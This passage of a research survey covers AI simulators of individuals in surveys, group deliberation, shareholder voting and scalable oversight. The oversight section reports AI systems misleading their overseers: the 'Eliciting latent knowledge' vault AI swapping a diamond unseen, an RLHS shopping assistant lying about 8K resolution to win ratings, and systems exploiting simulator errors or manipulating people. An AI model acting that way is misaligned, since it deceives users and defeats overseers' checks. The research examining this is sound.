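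Richer records or newer models could still give better results, and the tests cover only one published set of predictions and one political subject. But 0.22 is well below the level needed to replace even a tenth of a sample.

### Carrying a correction to other people

Developers would often like to measure the simulators' error in one population and apply the correction in another. A company might ask American users and then correct its simulators of users in India. The estimate would then be

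estimate for the new group = average simulated answer in the new group + average of (real − simulated) in the old group

This works only if the simulators make the same average error in both groups. If they overstate approval by eight points in the United States and by two in India, the correction leaves the Indian estimate six points too low, and simulating more Indian users won't help.

Wang and colleagues tried such a transfer by measuring the simulators' errors among participants in the political study. They then applied the correction to simulators of 1,387 Democrats and Republicans from Twin-2K-500, who had never answered those questions. Before the correction, GPT-5.4's estimates for the new group differed from the original study's real results by 26 points on average. A correction based on 115 real answers reduced the difference to seven points, and one based on 500 reduced it to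 less than four. For another model, Llama 4 Scout, the difference stayed near 30 points.

This doesn't show that the correction holds in the new group, although it looks like a success for GPT-5.4. The formula takes the simulated answers for the new group, subtracts the simulated answers for the old group, and adds the old group's real answers. With enough real answers, the corrected results differ from the original results only by the difference between the two sets of simulated answers. A small difference means that GPT-5.4 predicted much the same answers for both groups. Nobody asked the new group, so it is unknown whether the two groups really are alike, and Wang and colleagues therefore make no claim about accuracy in the new group.

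The transfer also made the estimates less stable. Estimating the best weight from 115 real answers gave a less precise result than those answers alone for all six models. The variance rose by 8% for GPT-5.4 and roughly quadrupled for Llama 4 Scout. An error in the weight multiplies the difference between the simulated averages for the people asked and for everyone. That difference is small within a single population, so a wrong weight does little harm, but it can be large between two populations.

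A developer can check a transferred correction by asking some people in the new group, but it can then use their answers to calculate a correction directly instead of transferring one.

### From a group to one person

The correction applies to an average, so the hospital can report that about 62% of its patients prefer response A. It can't tell whether a particular patient it didn't ask is one of them, because the correction doesn't make its simulator of that patient any more accurate. The eight-point error shows that the simulators favor A too often, but not which patients they got wrong.

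Estimating a group average doesn't require models of real individuals. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) invent a varied set of respondents, none of whom corresponds to a real person, and weight them until their combined answers match real survey totals. They then use the weighted set to predict totals for other questions in the same survey.

The method is better suited to evaluating AI systems than to collecting individual ratings for training. If the hospital takes a random sample of both patients and requests, it can estimate how often patients prefer a new chatbot to the old one. It could not learn from that estimate which of two responses a given patient would choose for a given request. It could calculate separate corrections for older patients, or for requests about medication, but each would need its own real answers. To correct the prediction for one patient and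 one request, the hospital would need the real answer that the simulator was supposed to predict.

The estimate also applies to patients the hospital could have asked but did not, because random sampling gave them the same chance of selection. It excludes patients who never answer such requests, have died, or can no longer express a view. Any correction for these patients has to be based on other people's answers, and the hospital cannot check it against answers from the patients themselves.

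## Simulated people in group decisions

A group decision combines what several people say, so a simulator that takes one person's place can be wrong without changing the result. If a simulator casts the ninth vote on a committee of nine that decides by majority, a wrong vote changes the result only when the other eight members split four to four. How well a simulator represents someone therefore depends on the group and its procedure, as well as on how closely the simulator's answers match the person's.

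### What makes a representative equivalent

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on a procedure for finding consensus. Three to five people each write an opinion on a divisive question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafts a statement that they might all accept. Each person critiques the draft without seeing what the others wrote, and the mediator revises it in response. A digital representative would write some or all of these texts in a person's place.

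There are three ways to define a representative that is equivalent to the person. The strictest requires it to produce every possible utterance u in every situation x with the same probability as the person:

P(u | x, representative) = P(u | x, person)

Only an exact copy of the person meets this definition, which counts differences in spelling and tone even if the mediator ignores them. It is also a poor measure of how good an imperfect representative is, because it applies to each utterance separately, and a small deviation can grow over several rounds as the mediator reacts to it.

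A looser definition requires that, at each step, the expected value of the next situation be the same with the representative as with the person, whatever value one puts on the situations that could come next. This definition takes the mediator into account but is still too strict, because only a clone could satisfy it for every conceivable procedure and every way of valuing what comes next.

Jarrett and colleagues prefer to compare only the expected outcome:

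E[payoff of the final decision | representative] = E[payoff of the final decision | person]

The payoff is how much a participant likes the final statement. A representative may raise an objection in other words, or in a different round, as long as participants can expect to be equally satisfied at the end. Every clone passes this test, but so do many representatives that aren't clones. Differences that don't affect the result don't count against a representative, but small errors that grow into large ones do. Jarrett and colleagues measure how far a representative falls short by the largest difference in expected payoff across all the procedures and payoffs under consideration.

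The choice of procedures matters because, in a majority vote that one side is certain to win, a representative could vote against its own person's wishes and still pass, since the outcome would be the same. Only a test that includes close votes would detect this. The definition also leaves out anything people may want from taking part besides the result, such as putting their dissent on the record when they expect to lose.

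### Replacing people's critiques

To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which 2,290 people in the United Kingdom went through the consensus procedure. The data cover 1,662 discussions, each about one question, with three discussions in a session of about an hour. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a participant's critique. Each model's input was the question, the draft statement and the participant's written opinion, sometimes with further information about the person. The test used 330 discussions and 462 participants excluded from training.

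The representatives wrote only the critiques, so the person had already stated their view on the question under discussion. This made the task much easier than speaking for someone who had never mentioned the subject. One participant accepted the idea of a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model produced the same warning. The smaller one generated text agreeing with the draft and praising it for capturing "the nuances of the issue well".

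The researchers replaced either one participant's critique or everyone's with critiques written by language models, and had the mediator revise the statement. The replaced participants' predicted satisfaction fell significantly when the models had no fine-tuning, but little or not at all when they were fine-tuned. In a second test, another language model compared each new statement with the one based on the real critiques. When the researchers replaced only one critique, all the models did about equally well, and the weakest was 13% below the best possible result. When they replaced all the critiques, the weakest was 30% below, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

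The good result for single replacements is weak evidence of good representation. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If the mediator would have ignored a person's unusual objection anyway, a representative that omits it does no measurable harm. The procedure is therefore least able to detect bad representatives for people with unusual views, who have the most to lose from them.

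No human judged the outcomes either. Models wrote the critiques and revised the statements, and a small model trained to predict people's agreement produced the satisfaction scores. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling a representative faithful, and leave that test to future work. They built the representatives to test decision procedures cheaply before people use them, and do not recommend using the representatives as substitutes for human accountability in decisions. Even testing procedures this way needs care. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents built from the records of real participants in a South Korean deliberative poll reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions later changed.

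### How agents redistribute influence

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind project, each agent interviewed the person it represented. It then argued for that person in a group of agents dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety, while another model drafted the budget. For a discussion of AI and privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

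The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions with invented people to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one its person wanted:

similarity = 100 − (sum of the differences between the two budgets) / 2

If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

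Agents got their people a better result when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later in the discussion. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on any of the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. The factors that did matter are unrelated to how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. Two people with the same opinions could get different results because one had a more talkative agent or a different AI provider.

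In the second part, 746 Americans tried three processes in random order. They took part directly in a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent represent them in such a discussion, and gave an interview to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that, on a satisfaction questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the gap between the single system and direct participation. On the 1–10 scale, they closed only a little over half. Having an agent and taking part directly did not differ significantly on fairness.

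Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But these are ratings of satisfaction and fairness, and someone can be satisfied with an agent that achieved less for them than they would have themselves. In every process, the other members of the group were AI agents playing invented people, so the study did not test a discussion among agents representing several real people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans. The researchers recommend using agents to extend people's input, not replace it, for instance in discussions too technical or confidential for most people to join.

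People may also adapt what they tell their agents. In Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a mathematical model of two people with one agent each, an agent fills the gaps in its knowledge with what the general population prefers:

agent's position = λ × person's preference + (1 − λ) × population average

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more, but revealing more takes effort. The group decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Suppose preferences run from 0 to 100 and the population average is 50. Alice wants 80 and Bob wants 30, so if they decided in person they would settle on 55. Alice tells her agent enough to raise λ to 0.5, so it argues for 65. Bob tells his agent nothing, so it argues for 50. The decision is 57.5, which is closer than 55 to what Alice wants and further from what Bob wants.

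In this model, people with opposing preferences reveal more than people who agree, because each has to counteract the other's influence. People who agree can save effort by relying on what the other reveals. Delegation never reduces the pair's total dissatisfaction with the decision, measured by squared distance, because the average of their true preferences already minimizes that total. It can still leave them better off overall if taking part in person takes a lot of time. The model is very simple, but it points to a real disadvantage for anyone who has little time to brief an agent or is reluctant to share personal information.

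### Choosing ten simulated people out of a thousand

A chatbot that answers a moral or political question has to settle whose views to include, even though it isn't making a group decision. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, argue that when a question has no correct answer, the main danger is that the model steers users toward a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. They propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE). If a user asked whether a country should have mandatory military service, for example, the system would first choose a suitable population, perhaps the people of the user's country, which the user could change. It would then put the question to simulators of individuals from that population, combine their answers into a response, and disclose whom it had consulted and how representative the response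 was.

Querying a thousand simulators for every question would be slow and expensive. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system could query only about ten of them and still represent large groups proportionally.

Suppose there are n simulated people and room for k answers. A group S that makes up at least ℓ/k of the people has a claim to ℓ of the k places. With 1,000 people and 10 places, 100 people have a claim to one place and 300 people to three. Let r_i(o) be how highly person i rates answer o. A selection is proportional if, for every such group S and every answer c that it leaves out, at least ℓ of the selected answers o satisfy

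max r_i(o) over i in S ≥ min r_i(c) over i in S

Suppose that all 300 members of a group would rate some omitted answer at least 8 out of 10. Then at least three of the selected answers must each get an 8 or more from somebody in the group. One member could be enough for all three. But the condition also applies to every smaller group of at least 100 within the 300, so fewer than 100 of them can be left without any selected answer that they would rate at 8 or more.

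The selection method works like a shared purchase. Each of the 1,000 people gets one token, and each answer costs 100 tokens. The rating needed for approval starts at the highest possible value and gradually drops. As soon as the people who approve of an answer have 100 tokens left between them, they buy it. The procedure stops after ten purchases, when all the tokens are gone.

To see why this is proportional, suppose the 300 people all rate an answer at 8 or more, but nobody has bought it by the time the bar has dropped to 8. They must then have fewer than 100 tokens left between them, so they have spent more than 200. Since no answer costs more than 100, they have helped pay for at least three answers, each of which somebody in the group rated at 8 or more.

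Ten answers can be enough for 1,000 simulated people because the guarantee covers only groups of at least 100. A view that 9% of them hold is not guaranteed a place. In one example from Kraiczy and colleagues, about 80% of the simulated people thought pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. With only four places, a group needed 25% of the people to be guaranteed one, so the roughly 20% who disagreed were not. Two simpler selection methods included dissenters but failed the test because they gave the large, like-minded majority too few places. A user who wanted to see the range of opinion might have preferred those selections.

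As described so far, the method needs every simulator's answer before it can choose ten. To avoid this, Kraiczy and colleagues represent views and answers as directions in an abstract space and assume that a person's rating of an answer is the cosine of the angle between the two. The rating is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an answer at a right angle to the person's view. A small model predicts the direction of each simulator's answer, the method uses these predictions to select ten simulators, and only those ten produce a full answer.

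The guarantee now has two sources of error. The simulation gap α is the largest angle between any person's real view and their simulator's answer. The prediction error η is the largest angle between any simulator's answer and its predicted direction. If all members of a group are within an angle β of an omitted answer, the selection has to include ℓ answers that are each within

β + 2α + 4η

of some member's view. The table shows how this loosens the guarantee for a group with β = 10°.

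| Simulation gap α | Prediction error η | Guaranteed angle | Guaranteed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 10° | 0.98 |
| 10° | 0° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 10° | 5° | 50° | 0.64 |
| 20° | 5° | 70° | 0.34 |
| 30° | 5° | 90° | 0 |

These are worst cases, and the selection could turn out better. But α depends on the worst simulator in the pool, so one very bad simulator among 1,000 is enough to make the guarantee useless. Nobody has measured α, because that would require people's real views on each question in the same abstract space. Simulators have done poorly on unfamiliar questions, so there is little reason to expect α to be small.

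A further step leads from the simulated people to the population they come from. If the system simulates a random sample, a group needs somewhat more than its exact share of the population to be sure of its places. For a population of N people and a chance δ that the guarantee fails, the number of simulators needed for an extra margin ε is

n = ln(2kN / δ) / (2ε²)

The number of simulators needed, n, grows very slowly with the population size, which appears only inside the logarithm. For 8 billion people, ten places, a 5% chance of failure and a margin of four percentage points, about 9,000 simulators are enough. (Kraiczy and colleagues give a margin of three points for this example, but their formula requires about 16,000 simulators for that.) With 1,000 simulators of Americans, the margin is about 11 points, so a group would have to make up about 21% of the country to be sure of one of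 ten places. This step also allows the selected answers to match the group's views less closely.

The two experiments tested only part of this. One used simulators of 310 participants in an online discussion of the 2024 campus protests in the United States, and the other used simulators of Reddit users who judge strangers' personal conflicts. In both, the new method produced proportional selections more often than random choice or a standard clustering method did, for every number of places from three to ten. It succeeded less often as the number of places rose, probably because more places entitle smaller groups to representation, and prediction errors affect small groups more. But the researchers had no access to people's real preferences, so they treated each simulator's answer as the person's true view, which sets α to zero. The experiments therefore measured how well the selected simulators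 represent the other simulators, not how well they represent people. Kraiczy and colleagues also leave open how a model should combine the ten answers into one, and they warn against using their selection method without good simulators and estimates of how reliable those simulators are.

### Agents that their users can correct

On *Habermolt*, real people do write the input. An agent interviews each user and keeps a written memory of their views, which the user can edit. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user sets and joins those where it judges its memory to be sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform then picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on how many agents rank each statement above each of the others. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed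 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

The agents' opinions resembled one another more when users hadn't been interviewed on the topic. The platform's developers compared opinions within each discussion on a scale where 1 means two texts are as similar as possible. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may differ from other users. Still, it looks as if agents often fall back on the language model's own view when their memory contains little about a subject, much as in Chen and colleagues' model. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

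Users seldom correct what their agent has written. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been content with their agents' opinions or may never have looked at them, and the data don't show which. The platform sends users a weekly email highlighting the contribution that a language model judges most likely to misrepresent them. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not those it has already given in similar discussions. Users also have more to check as their agents join more discussions.

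Users have even less control over the rankings. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent next checks the discussion. In the meantime, the winner can depend on placements that neither the user nor the agent has considered.

The developers also compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into a group statement, using ten discussions. Two language models judged the platform's own method the most representative of users' views. But its statements were vague, averaging 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). A single language model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9, but one of the judges found its statements much less representative, since a statement that specifies who must do what by when will lose the support of some of the people it is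 meant to represent.

### Voicing perspectives missing from the room

Habermolt's users have signed up, but the tool that Fulay and Roy tested in a student assembly represents people who don't know that the discussion is taking place. For each discussion, it generates three fictional people of this kind, for instance a facilities worker or the owner of a small local business. Each has a life story, a list of points on which they disagree with the students, and things they think the students have overlooked.

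The students were preparing questions for a panel of experts, and they included some of the invented people's concerns. One group asked how the university's environmental policies would affect nearby small businesses, closely following a question from an invented business owner. The students did not use most of the other generated questions, some of which repeated ones the group already had. After the day's sessions, students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. This change can't all be attributed to the tool, because the students had also spent the day in other discussions and there was no control group.

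Fulay and Roy did not ask any real business owners or facilities workers whether the invented ones spoke for people like them. The students could therefore say that a point was new to them, but not whether real owners or workers would make it. This gap is acceptable if the tool only prompts questions that a panel or a real business owner can then answer, but it becomes a problem if the organizers count the invented people as participants. One student warned that the tool could become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and a facilitator suggested presenting it openly as role-play.

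Critics object to more than inaccuracy. *Algorithms in the room* criticizes the idea of using generative AI to present the views of underrepresented groups to politicians and business leaders. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The university could have invited the facilities staff to the student assembly.

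### Votes for shareholders

Inviting everyone is much harder when there are millions of them. People who own shares through a mutual fund usually leave it to the fund's managers to vote at company meetings, and the managers know little about what each investor wants. Some funds now let investors choose among a few ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible signed up for a pilot program at Vanguard, a large fund company. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose to build a simulator of each investor from their stated preferences and have it predict their vote on every proposal. The fund would weight each prediction by the investor's share of the money:

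predicted support = Σ (investor's share of the fund) × (probability that the investor would vote yes)

Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their predicted probabilities of voting yes are 90%, 40% and 20%. Weighted by ownership, predicted support is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04, or 61%. If the fund first rounds each probability to a definite yes or no, support is 50%. Fulay and colleagues leave open which method to use, and whether the fund should split its votes in proportion to predicted support or cast them all with the majority. In a close vote, these choices could matter as much as the accuracy of the simulators.

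Shareholder voting is a relatively favorable case for digital representatives. Most small investors have no say now, so even a mediocre prediction could bring a fund's votes closer to what they want. Researchers could also check the predictions by asking investors to vote on past proposals. Investors would hear how their representative voted and why, and could correct it for the future, though the experience with Habermolt suggests that few would. If a fund only needs to know how much support a proposal has among its investors, it can more simply ask a random sample of them and weight the answers by their holdings. Simulators would be most useful if each investor had a separate vote to cast, or if there were too many proposals to ask even a sample about each one.

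Fulay and colleagues also hope that representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. This goes beyond a delegate's task, which is to carry out the views investors already hold. Past votes cannot test such predictions, because most investors cast them without studying the proposals. An investor assembly could provide a test. Under this existing idea, about 150 randomly chosen investors would meet, hear from experts and draw up guidelines for the fund. Researchers could build a simulator of each member before the assembly began, have it predict how the member would vote after hearing from the experts, and compare the predictions with the members' actual votes at the end.

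## Whether simulated judgment can oversee AI more capable than people

A fund could check its simulators against an investor assembly's votes. Anyone who oversees a very capable AI system may have no such check, because nobody may understand its work well enough to judge it. The case for using simulators there rests on three premises:

1. People's judgment is the standard that an AI system should meet.
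2. Oversight falls short because people have too little time to judge everything.
3. A simulator can supply a person's judgment cheaply and in any quantity.

If all three hold, developers can extend oversight as far as they like by running more simulators.

### Too little time or too little understanding

Using human judgment as the standard can mean using the judgments people actually make or the ones they would make if they knew the relevant facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF and several related methods assume that a reward function can represent human preferences well, so that an AI system does what people want when it maximizes the reward. In practice, the reward reflects what people approved of when they rated the outputs. But a patient who approves of a treatment wants it to work, and would withdraw the approval on learning that it doesn't. Developers need people's informed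 judgment. A simulator learns to predict their actual judgment, which is good evidence of their informed judgment when they understand what they are judging.

Lack of time limits human oversight. Suppose a company's AI agent holds 100,000 support conversations a day, and a trained reviewer needs five minutes to assess one. Assessing them all would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers. Good simulators of a few reviewers could do most of this work.

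Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, list three other problems, none related to time. Evaluators may see only part of what the AI system did, be unable to assess an important property of it, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct, or be unable to put a number on how much they value the result. Additional copies of an evaluator solve none of these problems. Copies can reduce random errors: if a tired reviewer overlooks an obvious fault 10% of the time, a majority of three independent readings will overlook it about 3% of the time. But every copy will miss a fault that the reviewer can't recognize.

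Current simulators also reproduce a person's judgments rather poorly. In He and colleagues' tests with annotators, even the best setup matched the annotator's own label only 58% of the time. Future simulators may do much better, but even a perfect one would have the same blind spots as the person it simulates.

### A diamond that only looks safe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explored this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a perfect copy. To predict the video correctly, the system presumably has to represent the swap somewhere in its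 computations, although the video doesn't reveal it. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to use those computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

They can train the reporter only on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" converts the system's internal information into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. (This term covers any model of human belief, not just a model of one individual.)

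| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Still there | Still there |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy | Diamond | Gone | Still there |

The reporters disagree only about the swap, which people would label wrongly. Mistakes in the training data can make training favor the human simulator. If 20 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the simulator can match all 10,000 by copying the mistakes, while a direct translator that is always right matches 9,980. Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with such errors, for instance by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong. They worry more that even perfect labels would not favor the direct translator.

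"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the human simulator as an accident that developers should try to prevent. Anyone who uses an individual behavior simulator as an overseer is building one on purpose. Making the simulator more faithful would not help it detect a swap that would have fooled the person.

More knowledgeable labelers help only up to a point. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the person operating the vault secretly exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so labels from the operator would expose a reporter that imitates this observer. But a reporter could instead imitate an observer who checks all 100, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network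 to predict something may take far less computation than training assistants to explain it. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does.

Another approach uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. A human simulator bases its answers only on the video and the actions, so it gives the same answers when these are the same. The proposal would help to detect human simulators, but an answer can vary with the facts and still be false.

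This argument is theoretical and deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show how often training real systems would produce a human simulator. They also suggest that an AI critic able to predict both what a person will conclude and what is true could point out where the person is about to go wrong. A simulator could supply the first prediction, but developers would still need a trustworthy source for the truth.

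### Simulating a person who has had time to think

If people's actual judgments are unreliable, a simulator could predict what they would conclude under better conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach "indirect normativity" because the AI system's goal refers to a process for finding out what is good instead of listing good things. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely. He considered the result the first precise goal that was "not terrible", but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

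In 2016 Christiano proposed a simpler version, called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), that gives the person helpers. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that imitates how the same person would answer if they had the machine too. Each simulated copy of the person can therefore pass parts of its question to further copies. Someone who couldn't review a large program alone might divide it among ten copies, each of which divides its share among ten more.

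Suppose each of the 111 copies, including the one at the top, has a 99% chance of doing its part correctly, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the final answer. The answer will be right only 33% of the time. Copies can check one another's work, which removes many random mistakes, but they all share the person's blind spots. HCH also assumes that people can divide any hard problem into parts they understand. Christiano himself guessed that a version built from predictions of a person would probably be less capable than the AI model making the predictions. There is also a tension between capability and safety, since a cautious person would be more likely to protect their own interests but would get less out of the machine.

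*Eliciting latent knowledge* sketches a version that moves in smaller steps. It assumes that an AI system can already truthfully answer simple factual questions about possible futures. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, say one for whom the system locked the door and one for whom it didn't, and chooses the one they trust more. The person needs to ask only ordinary questions, such as whether that future self is safe and has eaten. The system then predicts whom the chosen self would choose in turn, and so on through a long chain. Finally, it takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

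The system wouldn't need to predict in detail what distant people will value. It could keep people safe, preserve their options and leave the hard questions to them. But small errors at each step could add up, and the people in the chain might not notice manipulation. In one example, somebody watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips, though nothing looked wrong at any point. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many possible futures in which the person watched different advertisements. If the person comes to love paperclips in only one of them, the system should discount that conclusion. They call this their best guess and concede that reliable answers about futures that didn't happen may be hard to get.

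None of these methods lets anyone compare the simulated conclusion with the person's own. If a patient spent a year studying medical ethics, researchers could check what a simulator had predicted, but they would no longer need the prediction. They could test predictions about a week of study instead, but no observation would support assuming that the accuracy carries over to a year. This may not matter much for a factual question, since researchers can sometimes check the answer against the facts. For a question about values, the only standard is what the person would have concluded, and that may not be a single answer. Someone who hears the arguments for a view before the arguments against it may end up with a different opinion than if the order had been reversed, and whoever designs the simulation has to choose the order.

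### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré keep the evaluator's real feedback but interpret it differently. Their example is an early experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the praise as praise for grasping the ball.

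The method describes behavior by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball:

true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × how much the evaluator values it)

feedback = sum of (how far the evaluator believes each feature is present × how much the evaluator values it)

Suppose an evaluator watches a video, believes the hand grasped the ball and left the table undamaged, and gives 8 points. In another video, the evaluator believes the hand missed the ball but left the table undamaged, and gives 3. An undamaged table is therefore worth 3 points and a grasp 5. If the hand in the first video was only in front of the ball, the behavior deserves 3 points instead of 8. The developers could not have told how the 8 points divided between the two features from the first video alone. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations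 vary enough to separate all the feature combinations that can occur.

A simulator could be useful here if it predicted what an evaluator thinks has happened, rather than whether the evaluator approves. Researchers could check such predictions by asking the evaluator. But the developers also need to know which features the evaluator cares about and whether those features were really present. A second camera can show whether they were present in the case of the robot hand, but that information is missing for the swapped diamond and for a proof that nobody can follow.

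Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a more flexible model would also work if it covered every combination of values and feedback that an exact model allows, and if the evaluator's beliefs still removed the ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested the idea.

### Showing the consequences first

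Another way to correct evaluators' mistakes is to tell them how things turned out before asking for a rating. In ordinary RLHF, people rate a conversation when it ends, so the rating depends partly on what they expect to happen next. A chatbot can raise its ratings by raising those expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that knew the features of three products and advised customers who didn't. One assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it.

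Their alternative shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before the evaluator gives a rating. A language model serving as a "world model" predicts what would happen after the customer's decision, for instance that the customer finds the television does not have 8K. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the assistant's claims cannot influence the simulated outcome.

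Liang and colleagues tested the results with 200 people, each of whom shopped with one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The participants rated their assistant right after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Outcome for real participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
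|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally happy with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. This result is especially relevant to simulated oversight because both assistants had learned from the judgments of a general-purpose language model that stood in for customers. One assistant learned to mislead people and the other to help them because the judge was given different information in each case.

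The shopping task was an easy case, however, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact and any customer can recognize a good outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation. The method also fails if the consequences look better than they are. In the vault example, a simulation of what the owner will see next week would show a diamond on its pedestal.

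### When the simulator becomes the target

Keeping the world model independent removes the reward for misleading customers about the outcome, but the assistant can still exploit the world model's errors. If the world model is too optimistic about one brand, the assistant can learn to recommend that brand. The same problem arises whenever developers train an AI system to score well with a simulator, because training finds outputs that the simulator overrates as well as outputs that are good.

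Suppose a person would rate a system's outputs at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A simulator's ratings have the same average and spread, and correlate with the person's at 0.6. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, then

person's expected rating = 50 + 0.6 × (simulator's rating − 50)

The table shows what happens when the developers keep only the output that the simulator rates highest.

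| Outputs to choose from | Simulator's rating of the winner | Person's expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 59 |
| 100 | 75 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 69 |

Choosing still helps here, though the simulator's overestimate grows from 6 to 13 points. Rare but extreme errors are more dangerous. Suppose the simulator gives one output in 10,000 a perfect score even though the person would find it unacceptable. If the developers compare the simulator with the person on 100 random outputs, they have a 1% chance of seeing such an error. A search through 100,000 outputs will turn up about ten such errors and may well pick one of them as the best output.

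This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025) applies it to language models that imitate people. According to the paper, such a model is fairly safe by itself because it reflects a wide range of human values, but it becomes dangerous when developers put it inside a system that pursues a narrow goal. That system could use its model of people to manipulate them. A simulator is also easier to attack than the person it represents, because it can answer a million slightly different attempts at persuasion without getting tired or suspicious, and its answers help the attacker improve the next attempt.

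Developers can limit the damage by regularly asking real people to rate the trained system's latest outputs. The simulators' measured error on earlier outputs may no longer apply, since training has changed what the system produces. Reviewers could read a random 200 of the support conversations each day and correct the simulators if they had drifted. For work that nobody can assess, developers would need another way to check the simulator. If they used another AI model, they would need a reason to trust that model too, and the same would be true of a third model added to check the second.

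### An AI system that is only a simulator

The approaches discussed so far use a simulator to judge a more capable system. In *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, Biddulph (2026) proposes using the simulator on its own. Language models may think very differently from people, which makes them hard to align. An AI that imitated a particular person as closely as possible would in some sense be "trivially aligned" to that person. Biddulph expects that a bit of extra training could turn a language model into such a simulator, much as Branwen proposes in *Guardian Angels*.

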